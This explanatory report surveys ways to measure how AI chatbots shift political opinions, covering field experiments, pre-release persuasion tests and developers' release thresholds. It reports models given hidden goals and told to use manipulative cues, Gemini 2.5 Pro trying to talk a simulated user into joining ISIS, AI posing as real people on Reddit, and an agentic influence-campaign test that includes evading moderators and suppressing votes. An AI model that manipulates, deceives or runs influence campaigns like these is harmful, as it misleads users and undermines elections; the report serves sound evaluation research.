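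Crépon and colleagues (2013) used the design in 235 areas of France for *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*. They assigned 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of eligible young job seekers in each area to a counselling programme. People in the programme found stable jobs more often, but partly at the expense of job seekers who weren't in it. An experiment that compared individuals would have overstated the programme's benefit, because the jobs lost by people outside the programme would have widened the gap between the two groups.

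Two-stage randomisation assumes that effects don't cross from one area to another. This assumption is plausible for jobs but less so for politics, because people have friends elsewhere and a rival campaign may respond nationally. Two-stage randomisation also needs many areas, and the design effect applies here too.

### Encouraging people to use or avoid a chatbot

Researchers usually can't force people to use a chatbot for months or stop them from using one. They can randomly choose some people and encourage them, for example with money or a free subscription. If the encouragement affects opinions only by changing how many people use the chatbot, and puts nobody off it, researchers can calculate:

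effect on people whose use changed = difference in outcome ÷ difference in use

Suppose researchers encourage a randomly chosen group of people to use a chatbot. In that group, 60% use it, compared with 35% of the control group, and support for a policy is half a percentage point higher. Dividing that half point by the 25-point difference in use (0.5 ÷ 0.25) gives an effect of 2 percentage points on the people who used the chatbot because of the encouragement. Comparing the full groups avoids selection bias, since each contains the same mix of keen and reluctant users. But the result doesn't apply to people who would have used the chatbot anyway, and they may account for most political conversations with it.

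Weak encouragement also requires a larger sample. Detecting the 2-point effect means detecting a half-point difference between the groups, which takes about 156,800 people in each. If the payment were large enough to create an 80-point difference in use, about 15,300 per group would be enough.

*How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) is a good precedent for studying exposure that lasts for months. Researchers encouraged Americans aged 18 to 45 to follow progressive-minded creators from August to December 2024, and paid some of them to answer quizzes about the content. Among people who followed creators of at least some political content, the payments shifted policy positions in a liberal direction. Payments can also be used to reduce exposure, as when Allcott and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook.

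The closest precedent for chatbots is an experiment in *BallotBot*, by Ash, Galletta and Opocher. In October 2024 the researchers gave 1,463 California voters either the state's official voter guide or a chatbot that answered questions using the guide. Voters with the chatbot were 18% more accurate on detailed questions about ballot measures. The two groups did equally well on a similar quiz a week later, when they had neither source. After election day the researchers found no clear effect on self-reported turnout or on how people voted.

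The study had a control group in a real election, but it provides little evidence about persuasion because the chatbot was not instructed to favour a side and both groups drew on the same guide. The null result on votes is also imprecise. With about 730 people per group, the study could reliably detect only a shift of about 7 points or more, even if nobody dropped out.

The guide was a sensible control because a voter without a chatbot would still look things up. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) used another realistic control, internet search. People in the UK who researched political topics with Claude, GPT-4 or Mistral gained about as much knowledge as those who searched the internet.

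### Holdouts and staggered launches by developers

AI developers could run larger and longer experiments than anyone else. In a holdout, a developer gives a small random group of users a different version of its product. For example, it might turn off the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations for this group, or keep them on the old version of a model whose political answers have changed. It then surveys this group and the other users. Random assignment removes selection bias among the company's users, and the experiment can run long enough to measure slow changes.

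Facebook has shown that a holdout can last for years by keeping a random 0.5% of its users free of ads. Nine years into the experiment, Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked 53,166 users, some with ads and some without, how much they would have to be paid to give up Facebook for a month (*The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, 2024). The median was about $32, and the two groups did not differ significantly. The study could have detected a difference of $3.18, so the null result is informative.

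A holdout compares two versions of one product. It can't show how society would look without chatbots, because people in the holdout can still use a rival's chatbot and talk to friends who have the normal version. The developer also has a financial interest in the result, so outside researchers would need control over the analysis, as they had in Meta's 2020 experiments, and a public commitment to release the findings.

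In a staggered launch, a developer introduces a feature in different regions at randomly chosen times and compares regions that have it with regions that don't yet. Gerber and colleagues used this design to study political advertising during the 2006 campaign for governor of Texas. They randomised when about $2 million of TV and radio ads began in each media market and how heavily the TV ads ran, and they polled about 1,000 voters each day. They found what Aggarwal and colleagues call "large but short-lived effects". A single survey at the end, instead of daily polls, would have missed most of the change.

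A staggered launch captures effects that spread through conversations within a region, but the comparison ends when the last region gets the feature. A six-week delay can't reveal harm that takes two years to develop. With only a few regions, the design effect also makes the estimates very imprecise.

### When a government blocks a chatbot

Government orders and technical failures sometimes cut off an AI system for some people but not others, which gives researchers a comparison. On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority announced an order against OpenAI, which then blocked ChatGPT in the country until 28 April. Researchers can compare the change in an outcome in Italy with the change in similar countries. If agreement with a set of false claims fell by 1.5 points in Italy and by 1.0 in the similar countries, the estimated effect of the block would be a 0.5-point fall.

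In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) studied the block's effect on work by following more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The Italian programmers' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days and then recovered. Use of tools for bypassing internet blocks rose at the same time, so many Italians may not have lost access for long.

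Effects on programmers' output are relatively easy to detect because they appear within hours and GitHub records the output automatically. Nobody has a similar daily record of trust or political beliefs, and any effect on them in April 2023 was probably small because far fewer people used chatbots then. The main weakness is that Italy is one country, so anything else that happened there that month could explain the difference, and surveying more Italians would not fix this.

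Researchers could prepare for the next block or long outage by running regular surveys in many countries. The surveys would need to start beforehand, because people can't reliably recall what they believed a month ago.

### Panels that donate their chat logs

Most studies of chatbot use rely on what people remember. Researchers could instead ask members of a panel to download and donate their conversation histories and to answer a survey every few months. Researchers would then know what each person asked, what the chatbot replied and how the person's views changed. Logs from several chatbots would cover exposure that no single company can see.

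Researchers can collect conversations with consent. Zhao and colleagues (2024) gave free ChatGPT access to people who agreed to share their chats, and collected about a million conversations for *WildChat*. But the dataset has no repeated surveys of users' political views. People who know that strangers will read their chats may also avoid sensitive subjects, and those with the most to hide may not share theirs.

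Donated logs would improve measures of exposure but would not remove selection. In the BallotBot experiment, among voters who had the chatbot, those who used it more between the first two surveys scored higher on the second quiz. However, the randomised comparison showed no difference on that quiz between the chatbot and the guide. Keen voters probably used the chatbot more and would have done well anyway. A panel becomes much more useful if researchers randomly encourage some of its members to change how they use chatbots.

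### Multiplying exposure by measured effects

All these designs struggle to detect a small average effect in a large population. Allen, Watts and Rand avoided that problem in a 2024 study of COVID-19 vaccine content on Facebook. They measured how persuasive the content was in experiments and multiplied the result by how often people saw it. MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) describes the method:

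1. The researchers showed thousands of survey participants headlines from 130 vaccine-related stories and measured how these changed their intention to get vaccinated.
2. A separate group rated the headlines on qualities such as plausibility and political leaning. What reliably predicted a headline's effect was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine was harmful to health.
3. Using crowd ratings and language-processing software, the researchers predicted the effects of 13,206 links that were popular on Facebook in the first three months of 2021.
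4. They multiplied each link's predicted effect by its number of views and added up the results.

In a formula:

average effect per user = sum of (views × effect per view) ÷ number of users

In the first experiment, headlines with false information lowered vaccination intentions by 1.5 points, according to Iyer's (2024) *Reviewing New Science on Social Media, Misinformation, and Partisan Assortment*. But links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation received only 8.7 million of the 2.7 billion views, or 0.037 views for each of Facebook's roughly 233 million US users. The resulting estimates, reported in CIDRAP's *Study: Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance*, are that flagged content lowered intentions by 0.05 points per user, while unflagged content that cast doubt on vaccines lowered them by 2.28 points, 46 times as much.

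We can check the first estimate by dividing 0.05 by 0.037, which gives about 1.3 points per view, close to the effect in the experiment. The second is large because some accurate but misleading stories had very large audiences. One headline, about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after getting a vaccine, had 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links together.

The experiments randomised who saw which headline, so selection doesn't bias the measured effects. The method can also estimate a population effect far too small for a survey to detect. But the total it gives is predicted rather than observed, and depends on several assumptions.

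Adding up views treats a person's fifth alarming headline as having as much effect as the first. If a few heavy users accounted for many of the views, the total is probably too high. The calculation also assumes that headlines affect people scrolling through Facebook as much as they affected survey participants, who had a reason to read each one. Getting from intentions to vaccinations requires another assumption. A fall of 2.28 percentage points among 233 million users is about 5.3 million people. According to Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation*, the researchers estimated that as many as 3 million more Americans could have been vaccinated without the content, an estimate Allen describes as a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

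The finding that unflagged content had more influence than flagged content is more secure than the estimates of their total effects. Halving every effect would halve both totals but still leave unflagged content 46 times as influential. The ranking would reverse only if the assumptions failed very differently for the two kinds of content.

### Applying the method to chatbots

A developer could sample its conversations in the month before a referendum and sort them by topic and leaning, without showing researchers who wrote them. The researchers would then randomly assign volunteers to chatbots that behave in each of these ways and measure the effects. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users in the country and the results look like this.

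| Type of conversation | Number | Effect of each (points towards Yes) | Average effect per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers that lean slightly towards Yes | 3,000,000 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Ordinary answers that lean slightly towards No | 2,000,000 | −0.5 | −0.10 |
| Persuasive bots built by the Yes campaign | 50,000 | 8 | 0.04 |
| Total | 5,050,000 | | 0.09 |

Each conversation with a campaign bot is 16 times as persuasive as an ordinary answer, but more than half of the net effect comes from a slight imbalance in ordinary answers. A developer that looked only for deliberate manipulation would miss this larger share of the effect.

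A small error in the estimated effect of the ordinary answers also changes the total most. If the true effect of an answer that leans towards Yes were 0.2 points instead of 0.5, the average effect per user would fall by 0.09 and the total would be zero. The experiments would therefore need large samples to measure such small effects accurately.

Headline experiments also rely on everyone seeing the same words, but a user writes half of each chatbot conversation, so a second person can't have the same one. Showing volunteers a transcript would measure the effect of reading the conversation, which can be smaller than the effect of having it. Randomising the chatbot's behaviour, as in the example, is better, but volunteers may still ask different questions from people who really want to know how to vote.

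Predicting the effects of millions of conversations from a few hundred could fail too. In the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, how much people said they had learned from each version of the AI strongly predicted how much it changed attitudes (a correlation of 0.87 across 15 versions), but not how many signatures it got (−0.15). A predictor trained on attitudes could therefore rank conversations wrongly if the harm is an action.

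The calculation also leaves out conversations on other companies' systems, what users tell their friends, and any fading of the effect before the vote. Researchers could test the calculation with a developer holdout. They would use the logs to predict the difference between the holdout group and other users, then survey both groups. If the prediction failed for a difference large enough to detect, researchers should not trust the calculation for smaller ones.

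### Consent and elections

Experimenting on people without their knowledge can give realistic results, but it may be unethical. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The AI posed as people, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, it also guessed the other person's age, gender and politics from their earlier posts.

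The researchers told the forum's moderators about the study only after it had finished. The moderators complained to the university, Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish. Their draft reported that the AI changed people's minds three to six times as often as human commenters did. Apart from the ethical problems, this is weak evidence that AI is more persuasive than humans, because the human commenters chose which posts to answer instead of being randomly assigned to them.

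Researchers can get consent without revealing the full design by asking people to join a panel that will test different sources of political information over several months, and explaining the details afterwards. Participants know they are in a study but not which conversation is part of it. This makes the study somewhat less realistic, and the results leave out people who decline to join.

Withholding persuasion is easier to justify than adding it. Everyone in the Acronym trial would have been targeted with the ads even if there had been no research, and the experiment only removed some people from the list. Yale's ethics board waived a full review because an outside organisation had collected the data. An AI texting campaign could add a control group on the same grounds.

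Trials near elections also risk changing the result. In 2014, researchers from Stanford and Dartmouth sent about 100,000 Montana voters a mailer that placed candidates for the state's Supreme Court on a political scale and carried the state seal. The universities apologised, and a state official found that the mailer had broken campaign law. Researchers can limit the risk by randomly assigning equal numbers of people to chatbots supporting each side. If 20,000 people take part and the chatbots change 1.5% of their votes, the study would add about 300 votes for one candidate with all the chatbots supporting that candidate, but roughly none with the chatbots evenly split.

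Laws on campaigning also restrict what researchers can test. NPR reports that campaigns in California and North Dakota must tell voters in their first message that they are texting with a virtual assistant, so a campaign there couldn't compare disclosed with undisclosed AI. In the EU, Meta stopped carrying political ads in October 2025, which rules out repeating the Acronym trial on its platforms there.

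### Access to data in the EU

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets researchers request internal data from online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as very large. Detailed rules for requests took effect on 29 October 2025. Researchers apply to a national regulator and must show that they are independent of commercial interests, can protect the data and need it to study systemic risks in the EU. These risks include harm to elections. If the regulator approves, the company must provide the data, although it can ask for changes to protect security or trade secrets.

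Article 40 also requires these companies to give eligible researchers access to data that is already public. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing such access.

OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature in 2025, which is above the size threshold, but a company's duties begin only after the Commission designates its service. A small developer, or a campaign that runs its own model, would fall outside the rules.

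Article 40 could supply the exposure data, one of the two inputs to the calculation that Allen, Watts and Rand made. It doesn't oblige companies to randomise anything, so researchers who want a holdout or a staggered launch still need the developer to agree to it or a new law to require it.

| Design | What it estimates | Main obstacle removed | What it still misses | Best precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
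| Campaign holdout | Effect of being on one campaign's list | Selection | Vote choice, effects on friends | Acronym ads, 2 million voters |
| Randomised areas | Effect on a whole area | Interference within areas | Small effects, unless there are many areas | Ads for voter registration, three trials |
| Two-stage randomisation | Direct and spillover effects | Interference within areas | Effects that cross areas | French job counselling, 235 areas |
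| Encouragement | Effect on people whose use changed | Selection | Habitual users | BallotBot, 1,463 voters |
| Developer holdout | Effect of one version compared with another | Selection, short duration | Rival chatbots, effects on friends | Facebook without ads, nine years |
| Staggered launch | Effect of getting a feature earlier | Selection, interference within regions | Slow harms | Texas TV ads, 2006 |
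| Natural experiment | Effect of losing access | Lack of an unexposed group | Other national events | Italy's block on ChatGPT, four weeks |
| Donated chat logs | Exposure, and its link to changing views | Unrecorded exposure | Selection | WildChat, about a million conversations |
| Exposure × effect | Predicted total effect | Noise in population data | Repetition, fading, effects on friends | Vaccine content, 13,206 links |

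## What can be tested before a model is released?

Most of these designs need a model that people already use. Before release, a developer can find out how the model responds when someone asks it to persuade and how its messages affect volunteers, but not who will use it to persuade people, whom they will target, or how often.

Tests before release can't measure how many people will have persuasive conversations with the model, so any forecast of its effect on voters is very uncertain. A test might show that a conversation leaves people 2 points further to one side by election day, but the average shift across all voters would be 0.02 points if 1% of them had such a conversation and 0.8 points if 40% did. Customers can also write their own instructions for the model or connect it to data about voters, so the version people use may be more persuasive than any version the developer tested.

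### Ratings, attempts and simulated users

Developers and researchers use four kinds of test. In the simplest, people rate how persuasive a text seems. In OpenAI's ChangeMyView test, for example, a model writes replies to posts from the Reddit forum r/changemyview, and raters judge the replies. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, point out that the raters are not the people whose views the replies address. The test therefore doesn't measure any persuasiveness a chatbot gains by adapting to the person it is talking to.

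Chen and colleagues have a more basic objection to such ratings, which is that research on political messages has rarely found that the messages people rate as persuasive are the ones that change minds. A rater may admire a well-argued reply that wouldn't change its intended reader's mind. OpenAI relied mainly on such ratings when it classified political persuasion by its o1 model as a "medium risk", so the actual risk could be much larger or much smaller. Anthropic avoided this problem in a 2024 study by asking people for their opinion before and after they read an argument. Chen and colleagues still question that study's comparison of AI with humans, partly because the people who read the human-written arguments were much more likely to have taken part more than once.

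A second kind of test checks whether a model will attempt harmful persuasion at all. Kowal and colleagues' Attempt to Persuade Eval covers 600 statements, from harmless facts to conspiracy theories and incitements to violence. It uses three AI models:

1. The model under test receives an instruction to persuade a user that a statement is true.
2. Another model plays the user, whose initial belief in the statement is between 0 and 20 on a 100-point scale.
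3. A third model reads the conversation and judges whether the latest message is an attempt to persuade.

Because no human takes part, the test can cover subjects that would be unethical to test on people. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to talk the simulated user into joining ISIS. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that newer GPT and Claude models almost never complied on extreme topics, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request. These results are good evidence about a model's safeguards, but they don't show whether the messages would persuade anyone.

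The third kind of test does measure success, but on simulated people. In OpenAI's MakeMePay, one model tries to get another to donate money, and in MakeMeSay, to say a particular word. A developer can run thousands of these conversations cheaply. But the results apply to people only if the simulated target reacts as a person would, and many researchers dispute that it does. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) counts a significant change of opinion in either a human or another model as a sign of successful persuasion or manipulation. It placed most of the 18 models it assessed in the middle of three risk zones for persuasion. Changes in human opinion are stronger evidence, because a model might give way for reasons that wouldn't move a person, such as training to be agreeable.

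Only the fourth kind of test, a randomised study with human participants, measures how a model affects people. It is also the slowest and most expensive, and ethics rules limit the harm that researchers can risk.

### Google DeepMind's nine experiments

The most detailed randomised study from a developer is by Akbulut and colleagues (March 2026). They tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in nine experiments, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India).

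Participants first gave an opinion on a 0–100 scale. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three groups. The first group talked to a chatbot with a hidden goal, such as getting them to oppose a policy, and instructions to use manipulative cues. The researchers also gave the second group's chatbot a hidden goal, but they did not instruct it to manipulate and told it not to deceive or invent information. Conversations in both groups lasted at least five turns. Instead of talking to a chatbot, the third group turned over six information cards that favoured one side.

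Everyone then gave their opinion again and decided whether to act on it. In the policy experiments, they could sign a petition and donate part of a $3 bonus to a campaign group. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary $1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one, and could stake a $1 bonus that appeared to be real on their choice. In the health experiments, they chose between two food supplements and could give up some of their bonus for a trial supply.

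The table shows some of the results, converted from the study's counts into shares. "Changed sides" covers only people who initially opposed the position that the chatbot or the cards supported.

| Outcome | Information cards | Chatbot with a hidden goal | Chatbot told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
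| Finance: staked the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Akbulut and colleagues report these differences as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. In the policy experiments, 232 people changed sides after talking to the chatbot with only a hidden goal and 276 did not, so the odds were 232 ÷ 276, or 0.84. For the cards, the odds were 174 ÷ 379, or 0.46. Dividing 0.84 by 0.46 gives an odds ratio of 1.83. The share of people who changed sides was 46% with the chatbot and 31% with the cards, which is about 45% higher, not 83%.

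Gemini was most effective in finance, where both chatbots were clearly better than the cards at changing beliefs and getting people to stake money. In policy, they beat the cards on beliefs and petitions, but the difference in donations was not statistically significant. In health, only the chatbot told to manipulate made more people change sides than the cards did, and neither chatbot had a detectable effect on behavior. A developer that tested only health advice would have badly underestimated the model's influence on investors.

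The effects on actions were also smaller than the effects on beliefs. In finance, the chatbots raised the share of people who changed sides by 27 to 30 percentage points, but raised the share who staked their bonus by only 8 to 10 points.

Results also differed between countries. Of 24 comparisons between India and either the UK or the US, 22 were statistically significant, while the UK and the US mostly did not differ significantly from each other. People in India were more likely to commit to an action on policy and health, although their beliefs strengthened less often. But these comparisons combined people who had talked to a chatbot with people who had read the cards, so they can't show whether the chatbot's advantage over the cards was different in India. If 50% of people in India and 30% in the UK signed a petition in both groups, the countries would differ by 20 points even though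 the chatbot had no advantage over the cards in either. Even so, a developer can't assume that a result from the UK applies to India.

### Does manipulating more often make a model more persuasive?

Propensity is how often a model uses manipulative techniques, and efficacy is how much its messages change people's beliefs or actions. To measure propensity, Akbulut and colleagues used another AI model to check Gemini's replies in the policy experiments for eight cues, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency and blaming an outside group. The checking model detected at least one cue in 30.3% of replies when Gemini was instructed to use them, and in 8.8% when Gemini had only a hidden goal.

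The chatbot told to manipulate used cues more than three times as often as the other chatbot, but this made little visible difference to the results. In the policy experiments, 49% of people changed sides after talking to it, compared with 46% for the other chatbot, and 40% signed the petition, compared with 39%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

The relationship with belief change also varied by cue. People were more likely to change their beliefs in conversations where Gemini blamed an outside group or cast doubt on their other sources of information, and less likely where it appealed to fear or guilt. These are correlations, so they don't show that guilt backfires. Gemini may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting.

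Manipulation may still add something. On all 12 measures (four outcomes in each of three subjects), the chatbot told to manipulate did at least slightly better than the other, and on some of them the difference was significant. The 3-point gap in policy has a 95% confidence interval from roughly −3 to 10 points, so manipulative instructions could have added a lot or nothing. Only one of the chatbots was told not to deceive, so they also differed in more than their use of cues.

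The frequency of manipulative cues is a poor measure of outcome harm. Suppose a developer trains a model to stop appealing to guilt, and the share of its replies containing a manipulative cue falls from 30% to 10%. The model might still persuade as many people as before, or more. Measuring how often a model tries to manipulate people is still worthwhile, because manipulation is a process harm even when it fails. It is also the only evidence available on subjects such as terrorist recruitment, where testing whether the model persuades people would be unethical.

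It is hard to measure, so the percentages are less exact than they look. The AI judge was 95% accurate on clear examples but agreed with human labels on only 57% of harder ones. On a sample of these harder examples, experts' labels barely agreed with the judge's (0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and agreed even less with ordinary people's. The contrast between 30.3% and 8.8% is more reliable than either figure alone, as long as the judge makes similar mistakes in both groups.

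Simulated users distort the measurement further. With AI models playing the participants, the judge found manipulative cues in 64.5% of Gemini's replies when it was instructed to manipulate and 22.3% when it had only a hidden goal, more than twice the rates with real people. The researchers think simulated and real participants behaved differently. A developer that relied on the simulation would have ranked the two conditions correctly but greatly overestimated the amount of manipulation.

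### What the experiments leave out

The researchers invented the funds, the supplements and the campaign groups. Participants did not know this until afterwards, so they had a reason to take the choices seriously, but they could lose only a few dollars at most. Someone investing their savings might check the chatbot's claims more carefully, or be more anxious and easier to frighten.

Each participant also had only one session, and the researchers measured the results straight afterwards. Earlier follow-ups found that most of an immediate effect can disappear within months. Nobody knows whether the 62% of people who staked their bonus would have made the same choice a week later.

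Another limitation is that the information cards were themselves persuasive. In the health experiments, 46% of people who disagreed with the cards changed sides after reading them. The experiments therefore estimate what a chatbot adds to one-sided written information, not its total effect. The health cards, which imitated reviews by other users, may also have been more convincing than the finance cards, which gave analysts' opinions. Gemini's apparent weakness in health may be due partly to these stronger cards and partly to safeguards that made it repetitive on medical subjects.

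King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, calls the method a validated toolkit "to measure this kind of AI manipulation in the real world". King also warns that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it, which describes the method's reach more accurately. Google has released the materials, so other developers could run the same experiments on their own models. This would let researchers compare models from different companies on both propensity and efficacy for the first time. King says Google plans to extend the research to audio, video, images and AI agents.

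### What developers report

Google uses a smaller version of this study to assess new models. For Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), 610 people in the UK either talked to a chatbot or read cards. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the study found no significant difference in their efficacy.

This null result is weak evidence that Gemini 3 Pro was no more persuasive than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 610 participants, 421 talked to a chatbot. If half of them talked to each model, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 14 percentage points or more in a yes/no outcome such as signing a petition. It would probably have missed a 5-point advantage for Gemini 3 Pro.

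Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (August 2026) reported that the model could influence beliefs and behaviour in one-to-one conversations, but not enough to reach the company's early-warning level. Google gave no effect size or uncertainty interval in the card, which is a short summary that links to a longer safety report. It acknowledged that "testing environments may under-elicit capabilities", meaning that the model might be more persuasive if someone tried harder to make it so.

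Anthropic's recent system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models, put more weight on whether an AI agent could run an influence campaign by itself. In the test, described in *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, the model operates accounts on a simulated social network and has to get past moderators and opponents. One of the two scenarios is a campaign to stop people from voting. Anthropic tests a version of the model with less of the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, so that refusals don't hide what it can do.

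In this test, the less restricted version of Claude Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with the second tier of its threshold for harmful manipulation. But Anthropic says the test seems saturated, meaning that models now score too close to the maximum for their scores to distinguish them. The targets were also simulated, so the score is evidence that the model can carry out the steps of a campaign, but not that the campaign would stop any real voter from voting.

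Anthropic also tests how its models respond to harmful requests about elections. In July 2026, it added a set of longer conversations to these tests. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 gave fewer failed or borderline responses in this set than Opus 4.8 did. Like the Attempt to Persuade Eval, the conversations test whether safeguards hold. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also includes an assessment of harmful manipulation.

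In Google's tests, Akbulut and colleagues studied real people but left out the use of AI to produce material for a wider campaign. Anthropic's influence test covers that use but has no human participants. OpenAI's ChangeMyView, MakeMePay and MakeMeSay also don't measure changes in real people's opinions.

Different tests can also make the same model look safe or dangerous. Google DeepMind reports that outside testers sent Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy, and found few overtly harmful responses. Kowal and colleagues found that the same model would argue for almost anything. Both findings can be true because the testers used different prompts and defined harmful responses differently.

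### A better protocol

A pre-release study could fix most of these problems with methods that researchers have already used separately:

1. **Set the smallest effect of interest first.** A public body should choose it, and the developer should publish the plan before collecting any data.
2. **Make the model as persuasive as possible.** The developer should turn off its safeguards and try many sets of instructions in a pilot study, because a single instruction can nearly halve a model's effect.
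3. **Randomly assign people to five groups.** They would talk to the new model, the most persuasive model already available, a trained human persuader or a chatbot on a neutral topic, or receive a positive control.
4. **Repeat the conversations.** Each person would have four sessions, a week apart.
5. **Measure real actions.** Participants could sign a genuine petition under their own name and donate real money. Researchers would also record their attitudes, how accurate their beliefs are, and how often each persuader used manipulative cues.
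6. **Follow up.** Six weeks after the last session, researchers would offer a new petition on the same issue.
7. **Report every comparison as an interval.** The developer should publish the intervals whether or not the differences are significant.

Comparing the new model with an existing one tests whether its lasting effect is larger than that of models people can already use. This is more useful than testing whether the new model has any effect, because any leading chatbot probably does. Earlier models raised petition signing by 12.8 to 19.7 points immediately after a conversation. The comparison with human persuaders shows whether a campaign could get the same result without AI, and the comparison with the neutral group shows the new model's total effect.

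Suppose the public body decides that a lasting increase of 3 percentage points in petition signing would matter. The study needs about 4,750 people per group to have a 90% chance of ruling out an increase that large when the two models are equally persuasive. The positive control should have a lasting effect of about 3 points. Researchers could produce that effect by giving a persuasive chatbot to only part of the positive-control group, but they would need a pilot study to find the right share, because nobody has yet measured how long an effect on petition signing lasts.

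Human persuaders are expensive, so their group could be smaller. If 1,000 people each had four 15-minute conversations, that would take 1,000 hours and cost £140,000 at the £140 an hour that the professional canvassers earned in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. The comparison between AI and humans would then have a margin of error of about 3.4 points. The whole study would need 20,000 people at the follow-up, or nearly 29,000 at the start if 30% dropped out. That is fewer than half the number in the 707-issue experiments, although each person would give much more time.

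The developer could then report, for example, that people who had talked to the new model were 1.0 percentage points more likely to sign after six weeks than people who had talked to the older one, with a 90% interval from −0.7 to 2.7. This would rule out an increase of 3 points. With about 210 people per group, roughly the size of Google's comparison between Gemini 3 Pro and 2.5 Pro, the interval would run from −7 to 9, and the result would be inconclusive.

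To be safe, the study should use equal numbers of petitions on each side of an issue and avoid the weeks before a vote on it. It should also run in several of the countries where the developer plans to release the model. Comparing the model's effect between countries would require more than the full sample in each one, because detecting a difference between two effects takes more people than detecting either effect alone.

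The main practical objection is that four weekly sessions and a six-week follow-up take at least nine weeks, and developers often update their models faster than that. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists cards for three successive Flash models dated 21 July, 13 August and 2 September 2026. A developer could run the full study on the first model of each generation and a single-session version on later updates, repeating the full study if the short one found a meaningful increase. If the developer released a model before the follow-up was complete, it could keep stricter safeguards on political persuasion until the results arrived.

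## What should release thresholds for persuasion rest on?

A developer that has measured how persuasive a model is still has to decide what level of capability or risk requires it to add safeguards or withhold the model. This level is called a release threshold. OpenAI had one for persuasion but dropped it, and Google has one that it calls exploratory. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice must assess the risk from persuasion, but they decide for themselves how much is acceptable.

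### OpenAI's four levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rated persuasion by comparing a model with human persuaders. OpenAI reasoned that strong persuasion is normally rare because it takes people a lot of effort, whereas a model could produce persuasive content up to its own skill level at almost no cost.

| Level | The model is as persuasive as | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | OpenAI may release it |
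| Medium | Typical human writing, or a conversation with a randomly chosen person | OpenAI may release it |
| High | "A country-wide change agent" | No release, but development may continue |
| Critical | Nobody: it could get almost anyone to act against their own interests | Development must stop |

The ratings applied after safeguards, and OpenAI called the levels speculative. The scale jumps from an average person to someone who can persuade a whole country, with no level for a skilled professional in between. The High level would be hard to test because a national leader's influence comes from fame, organisation and airtime as well as persuasive words.

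In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), under which it tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria. OpenAI stated that persuasion does not fit these criteria but did not discuss each one. The last column of the table compares the evidence on persuasion with each criterion, and is not OpenAI's assessment.

| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | How persuasion fares |
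|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable path from the capability to severe harm | Probably passes, for example through false medical beliefs |
| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for severe harm | Partly: experiments measure the effect on participants, but not how many people a model will reach |
| Severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Doubtful: a changed election result does not count in itself |
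| Net new | Impossible at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021 | Disputed: propaganda is old, but millions of cheap individual conversations are new |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once or cannot repair | Mixed: most opinion shifts fade, but countries rarely rerun elections |

The requirement that harms be measurable is a weakness, but OpenAI's definition of severe harm probably excludes more. It covers only deaths, injuries and financial losses, which leaves out most of what people fear from political persuasion. Persuasion about health is the most likely exception. Allen and colleagues roughly estimated that up to 3 million more Americans might have been vaccinated against COVID-19 without discouraging content on Facebook. If one in a thousand of those 3 million had died because they were unvaccinated, that would be 3,000 deaths, enough to meet the definition.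 The content came from people rather than AI, but it shows that persuasion can plausibly do severe harm.

OpenAI also created a list of "research categories" for capabilities that don't meet the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. Some of them don't meet the criteria because nobody can yet measure them rigorously. OpenAI left persuasion off this list too, although it seems a natural candidate. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company handles the risk through its rules for model behavior, limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

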